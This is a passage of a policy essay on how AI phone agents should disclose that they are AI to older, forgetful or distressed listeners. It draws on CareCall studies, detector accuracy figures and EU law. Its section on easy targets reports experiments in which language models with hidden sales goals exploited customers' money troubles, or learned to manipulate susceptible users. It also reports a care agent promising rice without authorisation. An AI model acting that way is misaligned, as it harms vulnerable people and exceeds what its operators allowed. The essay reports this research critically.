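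How much memory problems matter depends on the length of the call and the gap before the next one. In Jo and Jeong's transcripts the average call lasted under a minute and a half, so many people with mild memory problems might remember an opening disclosure until the end of the call. Few would still remember it at the next call a week later. In a ten-minute sales call, they could forget it before they have to decide anything.

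CareCall has telephoned people with early dementia in Ilsan, north-west of Seoul, according to Jo, Epstein and colleagues, though their study didn't cover these users. One of CareCall's designers explained that when a user complains of being forgetful, the agent can usually reply, "It happens. I also forget about things sometimes." She worried that this reply would dismiss a symptom if the user had dementia. The reply also implies that the speaker is human, and a listener with dementia is the least able to compare it with what the agent said earlier.

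A South Korean service called A.I.ways Call is a harder case because it talks to people with dementia in a voice modelled on a relative's. According to Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*, the app tells users they are dealing with an AI. But that notice can't help much if a woman forgets it and mistakes the voice for her daughter's.

No study appears to have measured how long people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment remember an AI disclosure, or whether a reminder helps or upsets them. If reminders upset them, they might stop answering calls that can help keep them safe. The Star reports that a woman with mild dementia had wandered off and gotten lost when CareCall rang at its usual time, and officials found her because she answered.

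### Listeners who know and still can't act on it

Distress, debt and loneliness limit what people can do once they know that a caller is an AI, though they may have no effect on whether people know it. The customers in Luo and colleagues' sales experiment could refuse a loan and lose little. Someone three months behind on the rent who hangs up on an AI debt collector still owes the money, and may fear that hanging up will count against them. No published experiment appears to have compared how people in debt or distress and other people respond to a disclosure.

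People who depend on the organisation behind the call are in a similar position. CareCall users asked the agent for lunch deliveries, a refrigerator repair, money for treatment and company on a trip to the doctor, none of which it could arrange. Staff sometimes passed the requests on, but those monitoring the calls in Seoul had no power to grant them. The Star reports that the agent once offered, without anyone's authorisation, to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of money. That resident could have known the caller was an AI and still have waited for the rice, because an identity disclosure doesn't explain what the AI has the power to promise.

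Listeners who depend on a caller may also be less willing to ask whether it is an AI. In *REALITYTEST*, people were less likely to ask "Are you an AI?" outright in dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match. Someone who hopes the caller will arrange a hot meal has a similar reason to avoid giving offence.

Knowing that a caller is artificial does not stop people from warming to it. In Jo and Jeong's transcripts, one man angrily asked the agent on the fourth call whether it was an answering machine. By the ninth call, after it had begun asking about his bad back, he was telling it about his psychiatric medication. Users whose agent remembered them gave details of their health 342 times in 576 calls, compared with 182 times in 676 calls for users whose agent did not. A welfare service calls people largely to learn such details, because staff read the answers and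 can send help. An insurance company could use the same technique to learn what frightens its customers.

Older people may also judge synthetic voices more favorably. In *Identifying synthetic voices qualities for conversational agents*, they rated the voices as better suited to healthcare, housework and security tasks than any younger group did. That suggests a listener can trust a caller more because they know it is an AI.

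A randomised trial now under way, registered with ISRCTN as *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults*, is assessing loneliness, wellbeing, and cognitive and physical function in lower-income older Koreans who are offered AI calls. Trials like this could supply much of the missing evidence if they also asked participants who they think has been calling them.

### Differences among older people

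Most of the risks above become more common with age, which makes it tempting to treat everyone over 65 as vulnerable. The people CareCall rings in Jeongeup, a rural area of South Korea, show how much that would hide. Khor and Choi, in *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, analysed three months of calls to 2,727 older people there, using 17 measures that included how varied their words were and how long they stayed silent. They found six kinds of user:

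| Type | Share | How they behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 24% | Answered reliably but spoke little |
| Task-oriented | 23% | Dealt with the call briefly and efficiently |
| Expressive | 16% | Talked a lot, in varied language |
| Positive | 15% | Took part steadily, in a cheerful tone |
| Inconsistent | 12% | Spoke little and hesitantly |
| Disengaged | 9% | Rarely responded |

Designers should worry most about users who pick up every week but say almost nothing. These users are unlikely to ask whether the caller is human or to make an odd remark like Mr Dunne's about the journey home. An agent that waits for signs of confusion would rarely remind them that it is an AI, whether or not they were confused.

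Some people never hear the disclosure because they never take the call. In *Who is left behind?*, Choi, Khor and colleagues studied 2,990 people in Jeongeup, with an average age of 78, who had agreed to the service. About one in nine answered none of the 12 or 13 calls, and people with lower incomes or more difficulty with everyday tasks were more likely to miss them all. In the wider group, people who were older, lived alone or had more symptoms of depression missed fewer calls. An outbound service for older people may therefore reach those who live alone more reliably than those who are poor or frail.

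Older people's digital skills vary just as widely. A 2026 study by Kim, Hong and Jang sorted 1,239 Korean internet users aged 65 and over into three groups. The first solved technical problems alone, the second relied heavily on helpers and made good use of technology, and the third was largely excluded. The third group was older, had less schooling and included more women. The study covered only internet users, so the range among all older people must be wider still.

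Most older Americans aren't lonely either. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025) cites a national poll in which one in three reported feeling isolated.

Older people may be warier than younger people in some respects. In the FTC's yearly fraud figures, people in their twenties who report a fraud are more likely to have lost money to it than people in their seventies, though older people who do lose money tend to lose more. The figures cover only people who chose to report, and older people may be more willing to report a scam that failed. Even so, the figures don't support the assumption that older people are more trusting.

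*REALITYTEST* found that age was also a weak predictor of how people would check for an AI. All the demographic information together improved predictions by one percentage point, while information about the situation improved them by more than five. The participants were people who take online surveys, so the oldest and least connected were probably missing. No published study seems to have played the same disclosure to older and younger people on a telephone call and then asked them what was speaking, so the size of any age gap is unknown.

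## Deciding whether to adapt, and to what

Northgate Energy doesn't know whether Mr Dunne will miss a disclosure, and it can't learn from any study how many people his age would. It still has to decide what its agent says to him. It can choose among five policies, which differ mainly in how much it has to know about the person who answers.

| Policy | What Northgate must know about Mr Dunne | What he hears |
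|---|---|---|
| Disclosure on request only | Nothing | "I'm an AI", if he asks |
| Uniform opening notice | Nothing | One sentence at the start |
| Stronger uniform notice | Nothing | A plainer opening after he has finished his hello, and a reminder before he agrees to anything |
| Audience-level adaptation | Which calling list he is on | The disclosure Northgate has chosen for everyone on that list |
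| Individual-level adaptation | An estimate of his age, hearing or memory | Whatever disclosure the estimate calls for |

### Disclosing only when asked

Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue for disclosure on request. Their rule covers questions about what the system is, such as "Are you a human?", but not questions about a role it is playing. A chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but must still tell the truth if the user then asks whether it is human.

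Their main argument is that this leaves the user in control. Someone who enjoys talking to a fictional character can stay inside the fiction, and can step out of it by asking whether they're talking to an AI. Regular reminders would interrupt the fiction whether the user wanted that or not. If developers built the rule into the model, even a fraudster would have to risk being exposed when a listener asked, or work to suppress the answer, although models don't yet follow the rule reliably.

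Gausen and colleagues call this a minimum and want other kinds of disclosure alongside it. They concede that it "cannot directly help users who never think to ask", and suggest that public campaigns might teach more people to ask. They rejected a standard "safe phrase" that would always produce a disclosure, partly because it would offer less protection to people who had never heard of it. Relying on people to ask in ordinary words has a milder form of the same problem, since people with less experience of AI asked directly less often in *REALITYTEST*.

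The argument from immersion is much weaker for an outbound call, because Mr Dunne answered his telephone without choosing to take part in a fiction. Control over disclosure is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Disclosure on request makes sense as the main policy only when the listener already knows that the caller is an AI and has chosen to talk to it, as when a subscriber to a companion app arranges a call from a favourite character. On other calls, it should supplement a disclosure at the start.

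### One notice for everyone

A uniform opening notice, such as "I'm an AI calling for Northgate Energy", is easy for the company to give because it requires no information about the listener. A regulator can check the wording from a single recording, and the company can't use vaguer wording with the people most likely to buy.

But the same words don't leave everyone equally well informed. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 people Northgate calls have difficulty hearing, understanding or remembering what the agent says. Half of them take in the opening notice, compared with 95% of the other 920. In total, 914 people know they are talking to an AI, so Northgate could truthfully report a success rate of 91%. Yet 40 of the 80 who have difficulty don't know, and a misunderstanding may hurt them most.

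Disability law in some countries recognises this kind of unfairness. Britain's Equality Act, for example, requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and to plan for them in advance. Giving everyone the same notice is a weak defence if a foreseeable group of customers can't follow it.

A defender of the short notice could reply that the 50% figure is invented, as any other figure would be for now. If a trial found that listeners with difficulty took in a short, clear opening almost as often as everyone else, a one-sentence notice would be enough for most calls.

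### A notice designed for Mr Dunne

In the same invented figures, 46 listeners without any particular difficulty also missed the opening, perhaps because a child was shouting or a lorry was going past. That is more than the 40 who missed it in the vulnerable group, so even a perfect list of vulnerable customers would leave out more than half of the people who need help. This is a good reason to strengthen the notice for everybody. Kerb ramps built for wheelchair users similarly help people with prams and suitcases.

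Giving everyone the stronger notice would delay each listener only slightly, though most don't need the extra help. If the notice takes seven seconds longer, it adds almost two hours of people's time across 1,000 calls. A company that calls people uninvited has weak grounds for objecting to that delay.

Hang-ups matter more on a wellbeing call than on a sales call. A customer who declines a tariff after understanding who is selling it has made the decision that disclosure is supposed to allow, but an older person who hangs up on a wellbeing call may lose help they wanted. If a trial showed that the stronger notice led such people to hang up, a city would have good reason to shorten it and introduce the service in person beforehand.

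One notice also can't suit every difficulty equally well. Someone with poor hearing may benefit from hearing the disclosure phrased in two ways, while someone who easily loses the thread needs a short sentence. Language is the clearest case for adapting the notice, because a listener who speaks only Spanish needs the disclosure in Spanish. The agent can switch when the listener answers in Spanish, without judging the person's abilities.

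Some listeners with advanced dementia won't remember any notice. Limiting what the agent can commit people to would protect these listeners better. For instance, Northgate could require written confirmation from every customer before a contract starts.

### Adapting to the audience

Like Calder Mutual, Northgate could give everyone in a retirement-housing campaign an extra reminder, using only the calling list it already has.

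Groups are a crude guide to what people need, as the varied habits of CareCall's users in Jeongeup show. A campaign to people over 75 will reach retired telephone engineers, and a campaign to the general public will reach a 45-year-old with a brain injury. The engineer loses a few seconds to a longer notice, but the 45-year-old loses much more if general campaigns use a weak one. Adapting the notice to the audience therefore works best as an addition to a notice that is already good.

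The policy could also give companies a respectable excuse to buy lists they shouldn't have. According to The Record's *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients*, a Texas company called Datamasters bought and resold the names and telephone numbers of millions of people with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions, which advertisers could use to target them. Other lists sorted people by age. California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), reports that a settlement requires the company to pay a fine and stop selling lists of Californians with such conditions. The National Law Review reports that the fine was $42,000 and quotes the regulator's head of enforcement, who warned that the lists could be used "to target people for more than just advertising".

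A voice agent that worked through such a list could be predatory even if it disclosed perfectly. The operator should therefore choose whom to call for reasons unrelated to how easily those people can be persuaded, and only then fit the disclosure to them. Audience-level adaptation works best when the purpose of the call already selects a vulnerable group, as Madrid's did. It is a poor choice if the operator would have to buy health data to do it.

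### How much a voice reveals

Adapting disclosure to each listener could be more precise, because only people who seemed to need extra disclosure would get it. Most calls would then be shorter, and the agent might detect people whom an age-based list leaves out. These benefits depend on how well software can judge a stranger's need for disclosure from a few seconds of speech.

Estimating age from a voice is the simpler problem. In *VoxKnesset*, Marmor, Zulti and colleagues (2026) tested software that estimates speakers' ages on ten-second clips from four collections of recordings, including speeches in Israel's parliament and celebrity interviews. The best model's average error was 4.6 to 7.3 years when it was trained on other speakers from the same collection, and 7.6 to about 14 years on a collection it had not been trained on. A new calling campaign is more like the second case. An error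 of that size could easily put a 79-year-old below a threshold of 75, and age is a poor guide to an individual's hearing or memory.

General-purpose audio models also misjudge children's ages. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave models recordings of children aged 5 to 11 and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models wrongly answered yes in 2.5% to 42.5% of valid responses, depending on the model and the recordings.

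During this work, a faulty software library garbled the audio sent to one model. The model still returned confident age estimates with no warning, and they averaged 37 years for children whose average age was seven. After the researchers updated the library, the estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7. A similar fault in a calling system could result in thousands of vulnerable people hearing only the standard notice while the logs looked normal. An operator that uses a detector should therefore make the stronger notice the default and shorten it only on good evidence.

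Cognitive impairment is harder to detect than age. In *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025) reviewed 54 studies and calculated a pooled sensitivity of 80% (the share of people with the condition whom the tests flagged) and a pooled specificity of 77% (the share of people without it whom the tests correctly did not flag). Results varied widely between studies. One study detected only 44% of the people with mild cognitive impairment. Another detected 96%, but wrongly flagged more than a third of the healthy participants.

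Most of the studies also gave people a set task, such as describing a picture or retelling a story, and only four tested them remotely. Anna can't give Mr Dunne a task like that during her pitch.

A model that detects cognitive impairment from speech can perform much worse in a new setting. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, trained a model to recognise dementia from picture descriptions. On held-out recordings from the same collection, its sensitivity was 69% and its specificity 83%. When 22 retirement-home residents described the same picture, sensitivity was 70%, but specificity dropped to 52.5%, so the model flagged nearly half of the residents without impairment. That figure is rough because only eight residents were unimpaired. The test was also harder, because the impaired residents had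 no dementia diagnosis and some participants spoke Spanish. A company calling the public would face similar variety in impairment and language.

Many detectors work from transcripts, which are least reliable for some of the people the detectors are meant to find. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that speech recognition made more errors on voice commands from people with dementia than on those from people with mild or no impairment, two groups with similar error rates. The speakers with dementia also paused less than the others, whereas earlier research had linked impairment with more pausing. A detector trained to treat pauses as a sign of impairment in one setting could therefore give misleading results in another.

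The accuracy of mental health estimates varies just as much. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* pooled the highest and lowest results that studies reported, and found an average sensitivity of 84% for the highest and 63% for the lowest. An operator can't assume its own system would match the highest results.

### A thousand calls with a detector

Suppose that Northgate nevertheless finds a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which is better than the pooled results for mild cognitive impairment. In every 1,000 listeners, 80 have difficulty, and the detector flags 64 of them and misses 16. It also wrongly flags 92 of the other 920. So 64 of its 156 flags, or 41%, are correct.

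In general, the share of flags that are correct is

sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of listeners who have difficulty. When p is small, even a low error rate among the many people without difficulty produces more wrong flags than right ones. The assumption of 80 in 1,000 is realistic for cognitive impairment alone, since *CAtCh* (2025) gives estimates of 9% for all American adults and 19% for those aged 65 or over. The last two rows below show the effect of calling the older group.

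| Detector | Listeners with difficulty per 1,000 | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 80 | 64 | 16 | 92 | 41% |
| Pooled result from Jafari and colleagues | 80 | 64 | 16 | 212 | 23% |
| Retirement-home result from Lima and colleagues | 80 | 56 | 24 | 437 | 11% |
| Illustration, older audience | 190 | 152 | 38 | 81 | 65% |
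| Pooled result, older audience | 190 | 152 | 38 | 186 | 45% |

The detector's flags are more useful with an older audience, but an operator could also most easily justify extra disclosure for everyone in that audience.

If a reminder takes only a few seconds, giving it to 92 people by mistake matters little, and it may be reasonable to give it to everyone. Let b be the average benefit of a reminder to a listener who has difficulty, and k its average burden on a listener who doesn't. Reminding everyone has a net benefit of 80b − 920k, while reminding only the listeners the detector flags has a net benefit of 64b − 92k. Reminding everyone is better when 16b is greater than 828k, or when b is more than about 52 times k.

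That is less than it sounds, because k is small. If a reminder wastes seven seconds, b has to be worth about six minutes. If the reminder prevents a mistake for only one in ten of the listeners with difficulty, the mistake has to cause that person about an hour of trouble. Getting out of an unwanted two-year contract could easily take longer. The calculation also leaves out the 46 people without difficulty who missed the opening and could have used a reminder too.

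For low-stakes calls, such as moving a dental appointment, the same calculation can favour using the detector. It would also favour the detector if the extra help were expensive, such as half an hour with a trained member of staff. But the calculation includes only reminders and mistakes. It leaves out how the company must intrude on people's privacy to make the estimate, and what else it might do with the result.

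Timing is also a problem because the agent discloses in its first sentence, before the listener has said enough for a detector to make an estimate. The residents in Lima and colleagues' study each spoke for about two minutes. A detector could therefore affect later reminders but not the opening disclosure, unless the operator kept an estimate from a previous call.

### A health record from a sales call

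An estimate that Mr Dunne probably has a failing memory is information about his health. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows organisations to process health data only under narrow conditions, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that sensitive facts inferred from other data can receive the same protection. For a sales call, the most likely lawful basis would be explicit consent. The agent would have to tell Mr Dunne that software was about to analyse his voice for signs of memory problems, and get his agreement. His consent would mean little unless he could follow that explanation, and if he could, he could probably also follow "I'm an AI, not a person".

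Estimating age from a voice creates a separate duty to inform people. Under Article 50(3) of the AI Act, a deployer must tell people when it uses a system that categorises them by biometric data, meaning data drawn from their physical or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give classification by age as an example (paragraph 104). The law excludes a system that is ancillary to another commercial service and "strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". Northgate would struggle to show necessity because it could give everyone the stronger notice instead.

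So Anna would have to say that she was an AI and that she was estimating the listener's age, which would make the opening longer and harder to follow. Under paragraph 110, giving this notice does not make the practice lawful, because data protection law and the Act's prohibitions still apply.

### From extra care to easy targets

The detector's output would also be useful to a dishonest salesperson. A company that knows which customers may not remember what they agreed to could use that information to protect them, or it could call them first with a sales pitch.

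Experiments in text chat suggest that this risk can arise without a malicious employee. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a hidden sales goal that contradicted what each model recommended without one. Simulated customers then mentioned a difficulty, such as having very little money, or said the opposite. One customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. Without the goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

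Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so, although the basic instruction named only the goal. Among the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying money was no issue, and distress raised it by 6.7 points. Admitting a lack of knowledge did not raise it. Two of the GPT models showed no significant targeting, so developers can evidently avoid the behaviour.

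Training can teach a model to single out susceptible users for manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. Only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, but the models learned to recognise them from background details and gave them that encouragement, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. A company that trained a voice agent on completed sales could get a similar result by accident.

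Both experiments used text and invented customers, so they don't show how often real callers exploit people or how often people give in. They do show that a model with something to sell can change what it says when it has information about a listener's weakness. In the experiments that information was in the conversation, whereas a detector would supply it about people who had not shared it.

An engineer could reduce the danger by using the estimate only to trigger a reminder and keeping it from the model that does the selling. But the company would still hold the estimate, and a manager with a sales target could ask for it, so it is safer not to make one.

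The AI Act bans some AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or socio-economic situation. According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, the ban applies only when the exploitation aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of systems that target older people with deceptive offers and scams. The ban does not cover what the Commission calls "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to qualify if it operates transparently, allows free and informed consent, and follows other relevant laws.

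Giving Mr Dunne an extra reminder clearly would not violate the ban, but using the same estimate to sell him a ruinous contract could well do so. The law still leaves room for a good deal of petty exploitation. A tariff that overcharged him by a few euros a month might not cause "significant harm", and a recent bereavement is not in itself one of the listed vulnerabilities.

### Condescension and stigma

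Extra help can be insulting. Researchers call the slow, simplified, sing-song speech that people sometimes use with older adults "elderspeak", and many older adults find it patronising. If Northgate's detector flagged a sharp 80-year-old because she spoke slowly, she might hear three more reminders than her neighbour, and she would be right to resent that if she found out why.

Even a correct flag that a listener is vulnerable can harm them. Nobody should learn from an energy company that their speech suggests dementia. A flag kept in the customer record may also affect how staff treat the person on later calls.

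These are objections to singling people out, so they apply less to a stronger notice that everyone hears. They also don't justify saying nothing, which would be condescending in a different way.

The most respectful way to learn whether someone wants extra help is to let them ask for it. British energy suppliers keep a Priority Services Register, which customers can join if they need support because of their age, health or circumstances. A supplier could let people on the register choose to have an AI caller remind them more often that it is an AI, or to receive calls only from staff. Some people who need help won't sign up, and the supplier must keep the register away from its sales team. But when customers make the request themselves, the supplier doesn't have to guess about their health, and they can withdraw the request.

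### Reminders that respond to events

Under any of the five policies, an agent can also respond to what happens in the call, as the European Commission expects in its guidelines when a listener seems confused. Mr Dunne's question about the journey home is enough reason for the agent to remind him that it is an AI, and it doesn't have to judge his age or memory to do so. If he was joking, the reminder adds only one unnecessary sentence to the call.

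Triggered reminders have much of the appeal of adapting to individuals, because people who show confusion get more reminders than people who don't. The agent can discard its record of the event as soon as it has responded. But if the operator stored a count of each customer's odd questions, it would be building the kind of estimate that triggered reminders are meant to avoid.

Listeners who barely speak will rarely trigger a reminder that depends on their behaviour, but one triggered by something else, such as a request for payment, will still reach them. Triggered reminders therefore can't make up for a weak opening disclosure and work best when added to a strong one.

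### Which policy suits which call

For sales calls to the general public, the arguments favour a stronger uniform notice with triggered reminders, but other calls have different stakes and listeners.

| Call | Most suitable policy | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate sells tariffs to the public | Stronger uniform notice with triggered reminders | Trials show that a short notice informs listeners with difficulty almost as well as others |
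| A city rings people over 75 who live alone | Audience-level adaptation, with an introduction before the first call | The extra disclosure upsets people or makes them stop answering |
| A clinic moves a routine appointment | Uniform opening notice with triggered reminders | The agent starts to discuss symptoms or treatment |
| A subscriber arranges calls from a fictional character | An initial notice, then disclosure on request | Somebody else answers, or the subscriber seems confused |
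| A bank has too few specialist staff to help every customer | Stronger uniform notice, with specialist help for those who ask | A detector proves accurate on ordinary calls, and customers freely agree to its use |

Individual-level adaptation is most likely to be worthwhile at the bank, because the bank can't give everyone half an hour with a specialist. Even there, the bank would need to test the detector on its own customers' calls and keep the results from anyone in sales. It would also have to offer the same help to customers the detector doesn't flag, if they ask for it.

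## Writing the disclosure into the call

A policy of strong opening notices and triggered reminders needs a script that sets what the agent says and when. On a call where money or health is at stake, such as Calder Mutual's renewal call, the agent first works out who or what has answered. It then says that it is an AI, pauses, checks that the listener has understood, gives reminders when events trigger them, offers the option of speaking to a person and closes with a recap. No published trial seems to have tested the whole sequence. Its parts come from engineering research, health care and advice on telephoning people with hearing loss or dementia.

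Alzheimer's Society's *Telephone 121 conversations and interviews*, a British charity's advice on interviewing people with dementia, suggests sending an introduction by post or email before the call so that the caller isn't a complete stranger. It also recommends asking which time of day suits the person, because some people find calls harder as it gets dark. Northgate rang Mr Dunne at half past six. Some vulnerable people answer only familiar numbers, so the introduction could also give the number the agent will call from.

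### Who or what has answered

Fewer than half of an agent's calls may reach a person. Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva's *FEND* (2026) examined 1,000 randomly chosen outbound calls by voice agents from their company, Observe.AI. The first three columns below give the paper's findings and recommendations, and the last explains what they mean for disclosure.

| What answered | Share | What the agent should do | Disclosure |
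|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 48.1% | Proceed with the call | At once |
| Voicemail or an answering machine | 44.6% | Leave a message and hang up | At the start of the message |
| An AI assistant screening the person's calls | 6.9% | Introduce itself and talk briefly | To the assistant, then to any person who takes over |
| An organisation's menu or recorded greeting | 0.4% | Stay on the line | When a person picks up |

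The FEND system runs several detectors at once. One detects the beep after a voicemail greeting, and another searches the transcript for phrases such as "after the tone". A language model checks for signs of a mailbox or a company menu. The last detector measures the gaps between words, because people pause to think and breathe, while synthetic speech continues without these pauses. If no detector fires within 20 seconds, the agent assumes it has reached a person.

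In a test on half of the calls, FEND wrongly labelled 7 of 241 live people (2.9%) as automated. Older software can do much worse. Asterisk, an open-source telephone system, mistook 65.8% of the people in a public set of recordings for machines at its default settings, and 29.8% after tuning. It classifies a short "Hello?" as a person and a longer greeting as a recording. A person who still answers with a surname and number could therefore be disconnected before hearing any disclosure.

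An agent can't stay silent for 20 seconds while the detectors work, because most people would hang up. It should start its disclosure as soon as the greeting ends and let detection continue in the background. If the greeting turns out to be voicemail, the agent has wasted six seconds and can disclose again after the tone. Kumar and colleagues keep every detector running after it fires, since an assistant may pass the call to its owner, who then needs a disclosure too.

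FEND is weaker at telling machines apart. It labelled 18 of 35 AI assistants as voicemail, so an agent leaving a voicemail message may actually be speaking to an assistant whose owner is about to pick up. The message should make sense to someone who hears it live.

Kumar and colleagues write that detection of a machine on the line is "not a reason for a calling agent to disclose less", even if skipping the disclosure would save time. At their error rate, an agent that skipped it whenever a machine seemed to have answered would fail to disclose to about 29 of every 1,000 people who answered. They also warn that people with accents or poor lines, who are already more likely to miss what the agent says, may be mistaken for machines more often.

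### The opening and the pause

Calder's agent opens with "I'm an AI, not a person. I'm calling for Calder Mutual about renewing your home insurance." That is 16 words, or six seconds at 160 words a minute. The opening includes no human name and no "How are you today?" *Communicating with people with a hearing loss on the telephone*, hospital guidance from St George's, likewise tells staff to get straight to the point and make sure the person knows who is speaking and what the call is about.

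Sources disagree about how slowly to speak to people with dementia. *Communication tips*, from London's City & Hackney Dementia Alliance, recommends speaking slightly slower than usual, and the charity Dementia UK also suggests speaking slowly. But according to *The VOICE study*, which covers a training course for hospital staff, slow speech doesn't reduce communication breakdowns in dementia and can make them worse. *A framework for rehabilitation for older adults living with dementia* advises mainly against excessive slowness and puts more weight on giving people time to understand and respond. A designer can follow most of this advice by keeping the synthesiser at a moderate speed and adding pauses between sentences.

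Keeping to one topic at a time has better support. *What are the communication guidelines for people with dementia and their carers*, a systematic review of advice published online, places it among the strategies with the most robust evidence. The agent should therefore not mention a discount, a recording notice or a security question in the sentence that says it is an AI. If the law requires a recording notice, the agent can give it in a separate sentence after the pause.

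After the opening, Calder's agent pauses for two seconds. That length is a guess the company should test, but the City & Hackney tips warn that a useful pause may feel uncomfortable to the speaker. If the listener talks over the opening, the agent stops, waits and starts again from the beginning.

A listener who says "What?" may not have heard or may not have understood. St George's advises repeating the information a few times before rephrasing it, while the City & Hackney Dementia Alliance prefers rephrasing straight away. Since either problem is possible, the agent could repeat the main point in different words: "You're talking to a computer. I'm calling for Calder Mutual." This also replaces "AI", which is easy to mishear, with "computer".

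### Checking without giving a test

Asking "Do you understand that I'm an AI?" invites an automatic "yes". Health-care staff use a better method called teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain the information in their own words. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality tells staff to treat this as a check on how well they explained it. They might ask, "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?" If the answer shows a misunderstanding, they explain the point differently and ask again. A patient who repeats the staff member's exact words may not have understood them.

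The evidence for teach-back is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis in adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge, although *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) had presented the method as proven to improve patients' knowledge and self-care. The 2026 paper reviews nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was that caregivers gave children the right dose of medicine, but the interventions in those trials also included aids such as pictures and dosing syringes. One trial isolated teach-back by adding it to visual advice on how much toothpaste to use, and found no significant difference among 85 caregivers.

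The most relevant trial took place on an Australian pregnancy and parenting helpline. In *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, Morony, Weir and colleagues (2018) trained 15 nurses in teach-back and surveyed 637 callers. The training had no clear effect on whether callers felt they had enough information. Among the 127 callers with low health literacy, 77% of those whose nurse had the training chose the highest rating for confidence after the call, compared with 54% of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment. The trained nurses also became more certain that callers had understood them, but nobody measured callers' actual understanding.

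The trial concerned medical and parenting advice for callers who had chosen to ring a nurse, so it doesn't show that a check would help someone recognise an AI. Teach-back is still a sensible model, because the listener's answer can reveal a mistake.

But an open question may be too hard for some listeners. Dementia UK advises against open-ended questions for people with dementia, and the City & Hackney Dementia Alliance recommends yes-or-no questions, which AHRQ tells staff to avoid. A choice between two answers is a reasonable compromise. Calder's agent asks, "So I know I was clear, am I a computer or a person?" The listener can answer in one word, and a "yes" shows that they haven't followed the question.

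The first few words put the burden on the speaker. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends such a framing statement because it may reduce stigma. In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, a doctor admits that the method can sound condescending without one, as in "Tell me what I just told you."

The order of the answers matters too, because some confused listeners will repeat the last word they heard. If the agent says "person" last, these listeners will hear the explanation again instead of passing by accident with "computer". Someone who guesses will still be right about half the time, so a correct answer is evidence of understanding but not proof.

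Calder should ask every customer this question so nobody feels singled out. A clinic moving a dental appointment could leave it out because little depends on the answer. On its first wellbeing call, which is less rushed, a city could ask a fuller question: "If your daughter asks who rang today, what will you tell her?"

Morony and colleagues excluded calls shorter than four minutes, which they had judged unsuitable for teach-back. Calder's typical call lasts about four minutes, which is another reason to spend five seconds checking one fact rather than ask the customer to explain the whole policy.

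### Triggers and what to say

After the opening and the check, the agent repeats the disclosure when one of these events occurs:

| Trigger | Example | What the agent can say |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the caller's nature | The customer asks, "Are you married?" | "I'm an AI, so I have no husband or wife." |
| A sign that the listener takes it for a person | The customer asks if it has far to travel home | "I'm a computer, so I have no journey home." |
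| A request for money, personal data or consent | The agent is about to ask for a decision | "Before you decide, remember I'm an AI, not a person." |
| A transfer | The customer asks for a member of staff | "I'm putting you through to Aoife. She's a person." |
| A new person on the line | The customer's daughter takes the telephone | "Hello. I'm an AI calling for Calder Mutual. Who am I speaking to?" |
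| A long interruption | The customer comes back from answering the door | "Hello again. This is the AI calling for Calder Mutual." |

An agent that reacts only to "Are you an AI?" will miss many people who are trying to find out whether it is one. In 18.0% of answers in *REALITYTEST*, people asked about the other party's life or background, and in 10.7% they asked it to do something that would distinguish a human from an AI, such as join a video call. Someone who asks "Are you married?" may just be making small talk, but the same reply suits both cases.

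Signs of general confusion are harder to interpret. The UK Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for frontline debt management staff* lists unrelated questions, forgetfulness and not knowing where a debt came from among the signs that a customer may need support. It tells staff to presume that customers can make their own decisions and to avoid guessing what is "wrong" with them. It suggests practical help such as giving customers more time or asking them to summarise what they understood. An AI agent can offer the same help, and can remind listeners that it is an AI if they might be confused about who or what is calling.

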